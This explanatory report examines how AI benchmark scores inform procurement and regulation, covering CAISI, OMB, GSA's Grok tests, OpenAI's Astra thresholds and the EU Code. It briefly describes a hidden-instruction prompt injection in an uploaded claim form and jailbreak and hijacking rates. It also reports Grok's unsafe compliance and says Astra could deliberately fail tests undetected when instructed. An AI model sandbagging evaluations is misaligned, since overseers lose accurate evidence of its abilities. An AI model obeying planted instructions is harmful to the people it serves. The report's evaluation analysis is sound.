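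The choice of comparison models matters to a buyer. Most of the American models are available only through the developer's own service. The exception is gpt-oss, which people can download and run themselves, as they can DeepSeek's models. NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking or jailbreak rate for gpt-oss. A company that has to run its model on its own computers would need that rate, since it can't choose GPT-5.

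Some critics objected to the benchmarks instead. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular online thread in which critics called NIST's evaluation a "hit piece" and argued that private benchmarks are unfair to open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. Doolpa is a weak source for this debate, and the thread may have been about the 2025 evaluation rather than the later one that Doolpa covers. The argument is also weak, because a buyer's own work is private too, and a model that does well only on tests its developer has seen will do poorly on it.

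### Newer scores without the safety results

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
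| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore accounts for about six months of the apparent lag. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so the two agree on the score for at least that test.

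CAISI calculated the overall rating with item response theory, the method used in the HarmBench audit, and assumed that each model has a single ability. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The single-ability assumption hides how much V4's relative performance varies by benchmark. V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and much worse on PortBench, so a buyer can learn more from the row closest to its intended work than from the overall rating.

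CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This answers the charge that it cherry-picked the suite, though the suite could still have favored American models from the start. The statement also doesn't cover the chart CAISI set beside DeepSeek's own results. According to its caption, that chart shows the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lags, so a reader who saw only the chart would not see the mathematics results.

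In 2025 NIST listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings, but in 2026 its V4 model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model CAISI judged closest to it in price and performance.

The V4 evaluation covers capability and cost but has no results on hijacking or malicious requests, so buyers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek has fixed the faults that CAISI found in 2025. The 2025 rates may overstate V4's risk, but its better capability scores are not evidence of better security.

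CAISI did test safeguards when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. A buyer or regulator assessing the risk of misuse should therefore give a good refusal rate less weight when anyone can download the model. Resistance to hijacking still matters to honest users, who have no reason to remove it.

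### What downloads and bans can show

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about 11 times their earlier level. This growth came before the evaluation, so the evaluation can't have caused it. The starting level was probably low, because DeepSeek had released R1 that January.

Downloads are also a poor measure of adoption. One engineer may download a model several times and never use it, while a company that pays to use it online downloads nothing. Doolpa mentions developers who switched from V4 Pro to the smaller V4 Flash without noticing a drop in quality. These anecdotes suggest that some users care more about price than about the best score.

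None of this shows whether adopters relied on DeepSeek's capability scores when they judged its safety. One person may have downloaded R1 because its scores made it seem safe, while another may have thought it unsafe but wanted it because it was free. Figures from after September 2025 would have the same problem, since downloads could fall because of the hijacking results, politics or a rival's new release.

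Many federal agencies had already banned DeepSeek by August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*, so they can't have based those bans on the rates CAISI published the next month. FedScoop doesn't give the agencies' reasons, which matter because an agency can remove the danger of DeepSeek's app sending data to China by running the model on its own computers, but that doesn't help against hijacking.

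A federal buyer may also pass over DeepSeek because of its country of origin, without looking at any score. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States.

### What agencies must ask vendors

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum (M-25-22) signed by OMB director Vought (2025), contains little about public benchmarks. It requires agencies to test vendors' systems, as far as practicable, before choosing one. Contracts must also let agencies keep checking the system's performance and risks, for example every three or six months.

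An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, and it should resemble what the system will process in use as closely as possible. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must ask for enough detail to verify or repeat the tests where practicable. OMB also encourages contracts that require a vendor to restore the previous version when an update falls short.

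These rules deal with several faults of published scores. A vendor can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen, and an agency that handles benefit claims will learn how the model does on benefit claims. But a test on realistic data reveals only the faults that the data triggers. Suppose the agency tests a model on 1,000 honest past claims. It will find out how often the model makes mistakes on such claims, but not what the model does when a claimant uploads a form containing a hidden instruction to approve the payment. To test for that attack, the agency would have to think of it and add examples.

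M-25-22 also has large exceptions for national security systems and for AI features inside common commercial products such as word processors. It requires contracts to let agencies share test results internally, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them, so a city or hospital considering the same product may have to test it from scratch.

OMB's second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order against "woke" AI and is about bias and truthfulness. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

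- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

The cards in the second item often include benchmark scores and the risks the developer has identified. US agencies must now ask for these cards, unlike the British buyers techUK described, but may still lack the expertise to interpret them.

An agency that wants more can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, the instructions built into the model, and details of any training outside the United States. It can also ask for benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. These scores are useful if the vendor reports them separately, because easy questions like those in one half of BBQ can make a capable model look less biased than it is.

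M-26-04 doesn't tell agencies to ask how often a model obeys hidden instructions or helps with malicious requests. It says requests for extra information should focus on the two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency could therefore comply fully without asking for the two results on which DeepSeek differed most from its American rivals in 2025. It would have to test for these itself under M-25-22.

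### What the General Services Administration tests

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals that other agencies can use, so its tests can affect many buyers. It also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models before their agency buys one. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that a new safety team was testing models for performance, hate speech and resistance to attack. The team tries each model without a system prompt, then with one, then with a deliberately bad one.

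This design is sensible because a model that behaves well only under careful instructions is a bigger risk for an agency that writes careless ones, and a single score would not show this difference. Whitman also said that GSA approves models by "family", which is riskier because related models can behave very differently, as Alibaba's did in Lumen-bench.

GSA has since asked CAISI for help. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes an agreement under which CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two will also write checklists for other agencies. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its current tests or whether it would publish results.

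GSA has also written a contract clause that gives the government rights to evaluate the AI it buys. The draft covered bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that a revised version might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). By October, GSA had issued a version for immediate use that incorporated some public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

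### Grok passes one test and fails another

GSA's best-documented testing is of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, apparently after someone added an instruction not to shy away from certain claims. A planned federal deal fell through. GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, trying to reproduce the messages and find their cause. An official told reporters that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

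The deal went ahead in September, and any agency could have Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. In its announcement, GSA (2025) called the models powerful and stressed the low price. But officials hadn't treated power as evidence of safety, since they had run a separate test for the fault that worried them, as a buyer who discounts capability scores should.

GSA's later findings on Grok were much worse. On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* described a GSA team's report, which found that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter said GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns, although officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied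 that the agency had followed its established procedures.

The two findings may be compatible. Grok could behave acceptably under the safety team's guidelines and badly without them, which is the kind of difference Whitman's tests are meant to detect. The second team may also have used harder tests or a newer model. GSA has published neither set of results, so an agency that reads only the public announcements would learn that Grok was approved and what it costs, but not the conditions under which it fails.

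In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with Anthropic's Claude. The Journal's sources say these concerns deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, so a safety result seems to have changed what buyers did. But by February 2026 a Pentagon spokesman was looking forward to putting Grok on the department's AI platform "in the very near future". In March Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary whether the department had tested Grok at all before agreeing to let it into classified systems.

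Officials also found Grok's faults useful in war games. They judged it good at playing an enemy, a role in which a model that refuses too readily is less helpful. Because the same tendency can be dangerous in one setting and useful in another, an agency learns little from a pass or fail for a whole "family" of models.

Several civilian agencies continued to work with xAI. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began its pilot in June 2025, and that the Energy Department still listed pre-deployment testing as in progress in early 2026. The health department was using xAI's tools to draft documents and manage social media posts. In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring Grok for a high-level security authorization, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP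 High authorization*. That process checks more than 400 security controls, but passing it wouldn't address the GSA team's complaint, which was about what the model will do when asked.

Federal use of Grok nevertheless stayed low, according to a Reuters report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. One person told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot didn't meet its requirements. Grok had also made little headway among private companies, which hadn't seen GSA's report, so the safety tests may not explain the low federal use. Grok's reputation or performance could explain both. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he didn't consider Grok a peer of Claude on the capabilities that matter to the military.

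A good safety result didn't keep Claude available to federal buyers either. The NSA had found it less worrying, but Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, a condition that xAI accepted. That dispute, which had nothing to do with any test, led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic by March 2026.

### A cyber benchmark that buyers can't read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. This creates a measurement that bears directly on risk. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier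 models".

Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and gave officials 60 days to set the threshold.

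Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the questions and criminals from using the results to find the best model for an attack. But the order provides for sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate", and doesn't require the NSA to announce which models it has designated. If a buyer hears nothing about a model, that is weak evidence either way, because the model may have scored below the threshold or its developer may never have submitted it.

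Some cyber results remain public. In July 2026, after the order, CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They had tested Kimi K3 around the time of its launch, with its weights due for release by 27 July. Defenders need to know what attackers could do with a model that anyone will soon be able to download.

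The classified benchmark will be less useful to people who defend small organizations. Another part of the order tells officials to help critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could therefore receive a model because of its classified benchmark score and have no right to see that score.

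## When a capability score does bear on risk: thresholds and risk models

The classified cyber benchmark measures only what a model can do, yet US officials will use it to decide which models they want to examine before wider release. This makes sense for harms that require a rare skill. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network may lack only the skill, which a capable model could supply. He may get round the model's refusals or download a model whose safeguards he can remove. Hacking scores are therefore some of the best early evidence about this risk.

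### What a low score can rule out

An inability argument says that a model poses little risk of a certain kind because it can't do what the harm requires. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that shows why this works:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

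A low capability score can support a claim of low risk, but after a high score, evaluators still have to examine the model's propensities and safeguards. If there is only a 1% chance that a model can design a new pathogen, the chance of harm by this route is at most 1%, however likely the model is to help and however weak its safeguards. If there is a 95% chance that it can, the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on its propensities and safeguards, which the capability test doesn't measure.

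The argument applies only to harms that require the skill in question. A model that can't hack may still delete a database by mistake or agree to a wrong drug dose.

How much a failed test should lower the estimated risk also depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill always fails the test. If a model with the skill would fail a thorough test only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the skill to about 1.2%. If the testers allow so little time that a model with the skill would have a 50% chance of failing, a failure lowers it only to about 11%, even though the two failures would look the same in a results table.

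### How Astra reached the Critical level

Developers' safety policies use the same asymmetry. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commit to test for dangerous capabilities and, as a model approaches a threshold, to guard its weights against theft and limit misuse. They also commit to halt development or deployment if those measures aren't enough. Once a model crosses the threshold, safety depends on these safeguards rather than mainly on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities.

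OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either develop working attacks, without human help, on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first raised the possibility on 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal tests over the previous few days, together with experts' assessments, had convinced the company that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. The system card gives these results, among others:

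| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

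Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. This made the score weaker evidence of its ability, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

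The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI had experts supervise Astra for safety but forbade them to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it took control within 12 hours.

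Irregular, the outside company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. The browser result still stands, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, and a model may fail only because it needed more time or better tools. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could work at its highest effort setting with up to 64 helper agents.

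Still, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the successes would extend to other systems. It was reasonable to be cautious. If missing a Critical model would do 50 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards, the safeguards are worth having once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2%.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, because its policy allows a Critical model to go on sale with strong enough safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. Filters, account monitoring and limited access would have to stop the remaining requests, about one in 12. A regulator can learn a lot about Astra's capabilities from the Critical label, but nothing about how well those other safeguards work.

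### Why OpenAI kept biology below Critical

OpenAI used an inability argument for biological weapons. Its Critical level for these weapons covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering work without people. After replacing two older tests, OpenAI had four, and Astra scored below the warning level on each.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best reported result | OpenAI's warning level |
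|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells would package successfully | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes would affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolved together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

For the last three tests, OpenAI also reported results from a version of Astra that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. That version fell short too, so refusals can't explain the low scores. The tests used unpublished laboratory data, which makes memorized answers unlikely.

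The results are good evidence that Astra isn't an outstanding designer of viruses, but they don't settle whether it meets the threshold. OpenAI describes its warning levels as preliminary and says three of them were hard to set, although it surveyed 14 outside experts. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. They also test the model working alone, while the threshold includes a model that helps an expert, and a mediocre predictor might still save a skilled biologist months of work.

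An outside evaluation also found an ability that these four tests don't cover. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, reported that Astra was the first model in its tests to generate designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. This result isn't evidence that Astra can make a weapon, but it shows why an inability argument needs tests of every likely route to the harm. A model that fails all four tests can still succeed by a route they don't cover.

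### From benchmark scores to expected damage

A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer should add safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much damage the model might cause or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. Other industries set limits on the harm itself. Murray and colleagues cite US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They want AI developers and regulators to be able to set similar limits.

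Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate the damage. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states, and estimated the yearly losses from each:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 12 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to about $23 million a year, because these modest increases multiply.

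The researchers break an attack into steps, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the files. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that an attack fails if any step fails. They therefore calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying together the chance of success at each step, given success at the step before. If AI raises gangs' chance of getting into a network from 20% to 40%, the number of successful attacks doubles, even if AI doesn't help with any other step.

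The risk model uses scores from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The model uses Cybench mainly for steps that need cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for breaking into realistic software.

The first conversion turns a benchmark percentage into a single task. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, or 22 of the 40 exercises. The researchers ranked the exercises by how long the fastest human team had taken, and treated the score as the ability to solve everything up to an exercise called Labyrinth Linguist. They converted the best BountyBench result, 12.5%, equivalent to five of the 40 tasks, into a task called Paddle. This loses some information, because a model may solve a hard exercise and fail an easier one.

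Experts then estimate what an attacker could do with an AI at that level. For the scenario of ransomware against small businesses, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each pairing of ten factors in the damage calculation with five benchmark tasks. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, discussing their answers online and then giving a second set. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

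Nobody has measured how an AI model's ability to solve Labyrinth Linguist changes the number of ransomware gangs, so experts estimate the effect. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of yearly losses.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Nine experts didn't have time to make estimates for every scenario, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The model was therefore estimating the risk from AI at a capability level set partly by its own Cybench score. One human expert checked all of its estimates for implausible values.

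In the ransomware scenario, for which both Claude and human experts gave estimates, Claude's figures for the chance of success at each step differed from the human figures by 6% on average. Its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. In the extreme case where Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human product, which would be about 37 times as large. Murray and colleagues report that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's.

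The human estimates were not very reliable either. Experts should usually give wider ranges when they disagree with everyone else, but the correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One person estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its level without AI, apparently overlooking the starting figure. A few very large values pulled the experts' average estimate of total damage above the middle half of their own distribution.

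With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by powerful states and for ransomware against large companies. The model's reasoning was that current AI would get in the way of skilled attackers, but the fall may owe something to the arithmetic. For quantities, the average depends on the extremes as well as the best guess:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

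Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 2, with a range of 1 to 21 and an average of 5. If Claude keeps the best guess of 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average drops to 2, although nobody has said that attacks will become less common. The researchers noticed that Claude often narrowed ranges in this way.

Current AI increased the estimated danger most in the phishing scenario. Claude justified the increase by citing AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about victims. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, so the scores provided little of the relevant evidence.

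The estimates also assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI. The researchers rightly advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The model is more useful for showing where experts disagree and which missing benchmark would help most. People can also check its predictions against real losses. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly change, they can go back and find the faulty estimate.

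### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

European rules let a provider use benchmark scores to reduce its safety obligations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

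A provider first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, even if it never went through that assessment. The provider must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

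The provider may then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- On relevant, up-to-date tests that are quick to run, it never scores higher than the reference model, apart from a "negligible margin of error".
- There are "no known differences" in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards likely to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to expect such an increase.

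The second condition is an inability argument by comparison. If the old model was too weak to help much with an attack, a new one that scores no higher probably is too. The third condition covers what the scores don't measure, so a provider can't use equal hacking scores to excuse a new model that is much more prone to attack.

A margin of error is needed because scores vary by chance. If two equally capable models took eight independent benchmarks with no ties, the new one would beat the old one on at least one benchmark 255 times out of 256. But a generous margin would let a slightly more dangerous model through. The Code permits providers to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase risk, but also instructs them to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. These provisions are in tension, and the provider is the first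 to judge how to balance them.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that its provider may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. So a favourable benchmark comparison can leave buyers with less safety information about a model. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

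### Tests that miss what a model can do

A low score is reassuring only to the extent that evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability, and refusals alone can hide a skill. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures. OpenAI used the higher one, which is the safer choice when arguing that a model lacks a capability.

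The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the European Commission's Code, notes reports of cyber tests with flexible output limits and weapons-related tests that counted success across five attempts. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. It suggests that 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations.

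A model that recognizes a test and fails on purpose is harder to deal with. Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI told it to, which weakens any argument based on its low scores. The Code asks providers to minimize such deception and mentions extra training as one method. Training a model on the task rewards right answers, which makes a skill harder to hide, but it might not expose a model that can also manipulate its own training.

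When a stronger model scores zero on a test where a weaker one did not, evaluators should look for a fault in the test before they treat the score as proof of inability. On a biology test that OpenAI has retired, Astra scored 0%, while the weaker Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI found that the label on a setting had revealed the number of correct answers to some earlier versions of the model. OpenAI doesn't suggest that Astra failed deliberately.

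A benchmark on which models get nearly everything right can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how far. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for its High cyber level for this reason. Under the EU's rule, if Astra were the reference model, any successor that also scored 100% on ExploitBench would count as no more capable on that test, even if it could break into twice as many real systems. The Code's call for up-to-date benchmarks should prevent this if better ones exist. The cyber-risk model has the same ceiling, since an AI that solves every task on both benchmarks gets the highest estimate, and a stronger AI would get the same one.

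### General indices and narrow skills

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, as CAISI's overall rating does. It is less likely than a single test to reach its ceiling, and it can indicate danger. In the 2024 audit of safety benchmarks, models with higher general capability almost always scored higher on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

An index could also help show whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. If a rating had risen by 15 points a year and then rose by 30, faster research would be one possible cause. More spending on computers would be another, and the index wouldn't show which was responsible. The change would also show up late, because researchers would have to work faster for some time before better models appeared.

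OpenAI tests research work more directly. One test uses 41 real faults from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which is below OpenAI's warning level for its High threshold in AI self-improvement. Such a test can provide a warning before research speeds up, but it covers only debugging. OpenAI pairs it with tests of training models and making code run faster.

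Astra also shows how a general index could mislead someone about a narrow skill. It broke ten of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, where Sol had broken one, but it scored 0.528 at predicting which virus shells would package successfully, about the same as Sol's 0.529. A regulator who saw only a large rise in an overall rating might have expected a similar jump in biology. The virus result alone would not have shown how much better the model had become at breaking into computers.

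## A formal test of whether a score settles a deployment decision

A regulator who relies on a single rating could check in advance which decisions that rating can support. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, May 2026) proposes a test for this. For each system, an evaluator needs to know the benchmark result, which the paper calls the evidence, and the right action, such as deploying or rejecting the system. The benchmark is complete for that decision if any two systems with the same evidence have the same right action.

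Mansouri and Arai borrow the word "fiber" from mathematics for a group of systems that share a result. If everything in the group should be deployed, a buyer who sees that result knows what to do. If the group also contains systems that should be rejected, it is mixed, and the result can't settle the decision. In symbols, with E(s) for the evidence about system s and D(s) for the right action, a complete benchmark has some rule φ for which

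D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s

The rule φ works like a lookup table that lists one action for each result. No such table can exist if a group is mixed, because the same result would require two different actions.

Further calculation can't distinguish two systems with identical results, because any average, rank or confidence interval an evaluator calculates from those results alone will also be identical. To tell the systems apart, the evaluator needs new information, such as another measurement or a reliable fact about how they work.

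Completeness is a much higher standard than relevance. A coding score with a likelihood ratio of 3 should change a buyer's estimate of a risk, but the right action may still differ between systems with that score. A benchmark can also settle the decision only at one end of its scale. For example, a very low hacking score can show that a model needs no extra cyber safeguards.

### Two models with the same score

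In an invented example, a company is choosing among four models for a coding agent and will reject any that takes an unauthorized action in more than 1% of runs.

| Model | Coding score | Runs with an unauthorized action | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0.1% | Deploy |
| B | 82% | 4% | Reject |
| C | 74% | 0.5% | Deploy |
| D | 61% | 3% | Reject |

A and B form a mixed group. C and D each have a score that no other system shares, so the score formally settles the decision for them. Mansouri and Arai call the share of systems in unmixed groups the certifiable fraction, which is 50% here.

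The company could buy a second coding benchmark for $100, but if A and B tie on that too, the fraction stays at 50%. It would do better to give each agent tasks in which it could exceed its permissions, and count how often it does. If an agent completes n such runs without a violation, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Mansouri and Arai use this formula to decide how far to trust a group whose members have all agreed so far, but it also applies to test runs. Ruling out a violation rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs, which cost about $600 per model at $2 a run. However, A has about a 26% chance of committing at least one violation in 299 runs, so the company would often reject a model it should accept. A test that allows one violation needs 473 runs and costs $946, and A would pass it about 92% of the time. B would typically reach its second violation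 after about 50 runs, so rejecting it would cost about $100.

The extra measurement therefore costs about $1,050 for the two models. If deploying B would do $10,000 of damage, choosing between A and B by tossing a coin has an expected cost of $5,000, so the test is well worth its price. Mansouri and Arai want benchmark reports to include a completion curve, which shows how much of the decision buyers could settle at each level of spending on further tests.

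The researchers offer free software for this, hosted on GitHub by E-zClap in *BenchCert*. A user supplies a spreadsheet of benchmark results, right actions and possible extra measurements with their costs. The program lists the mixed groups and recommends what to measure next. But the spreadsheet must contain the right action for every system, and a buyer doesn't know the right action for a new model. Someone would have to measure unauthorized actions in earlier models and assume that new models resemble them.

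### Simulations and laboratory data

Mansouri and Arai first tested the idea on simulated candidates, each a point in an eight-dimensional space. The benchmark measured the equivalent of three dimensions, and the deployment decision depended on a quantity that lay partly or mostly outside those three.

The researchers used conformal prediction, a standard method that sets a range around each prediction so that the ranges contain the true value a chosen share of the time (here 95%). The ranges contained the benchmark quantity 94.98% of the time, but the same ranges contained the deployment quantity only 10.07% of the time. The method's coverage applies only to the quantity used to set the ranges, so this result wasn't a failure of the method. Ranges set with deployment data contained the deployment quantity 94.42% of the time. Similarly, a 95% confidence interval around a coding score applies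 to coding ability and may be far off for unauthorized actions.

Another simulation gave the benchmark no error at all. The remaining uncertainty then depended on g, the size of the part of the deployment quantity that the benchmark can't detect, and R, how far candidates with the same result can differ in that part:

distance between true value and estimate ≤ R × g

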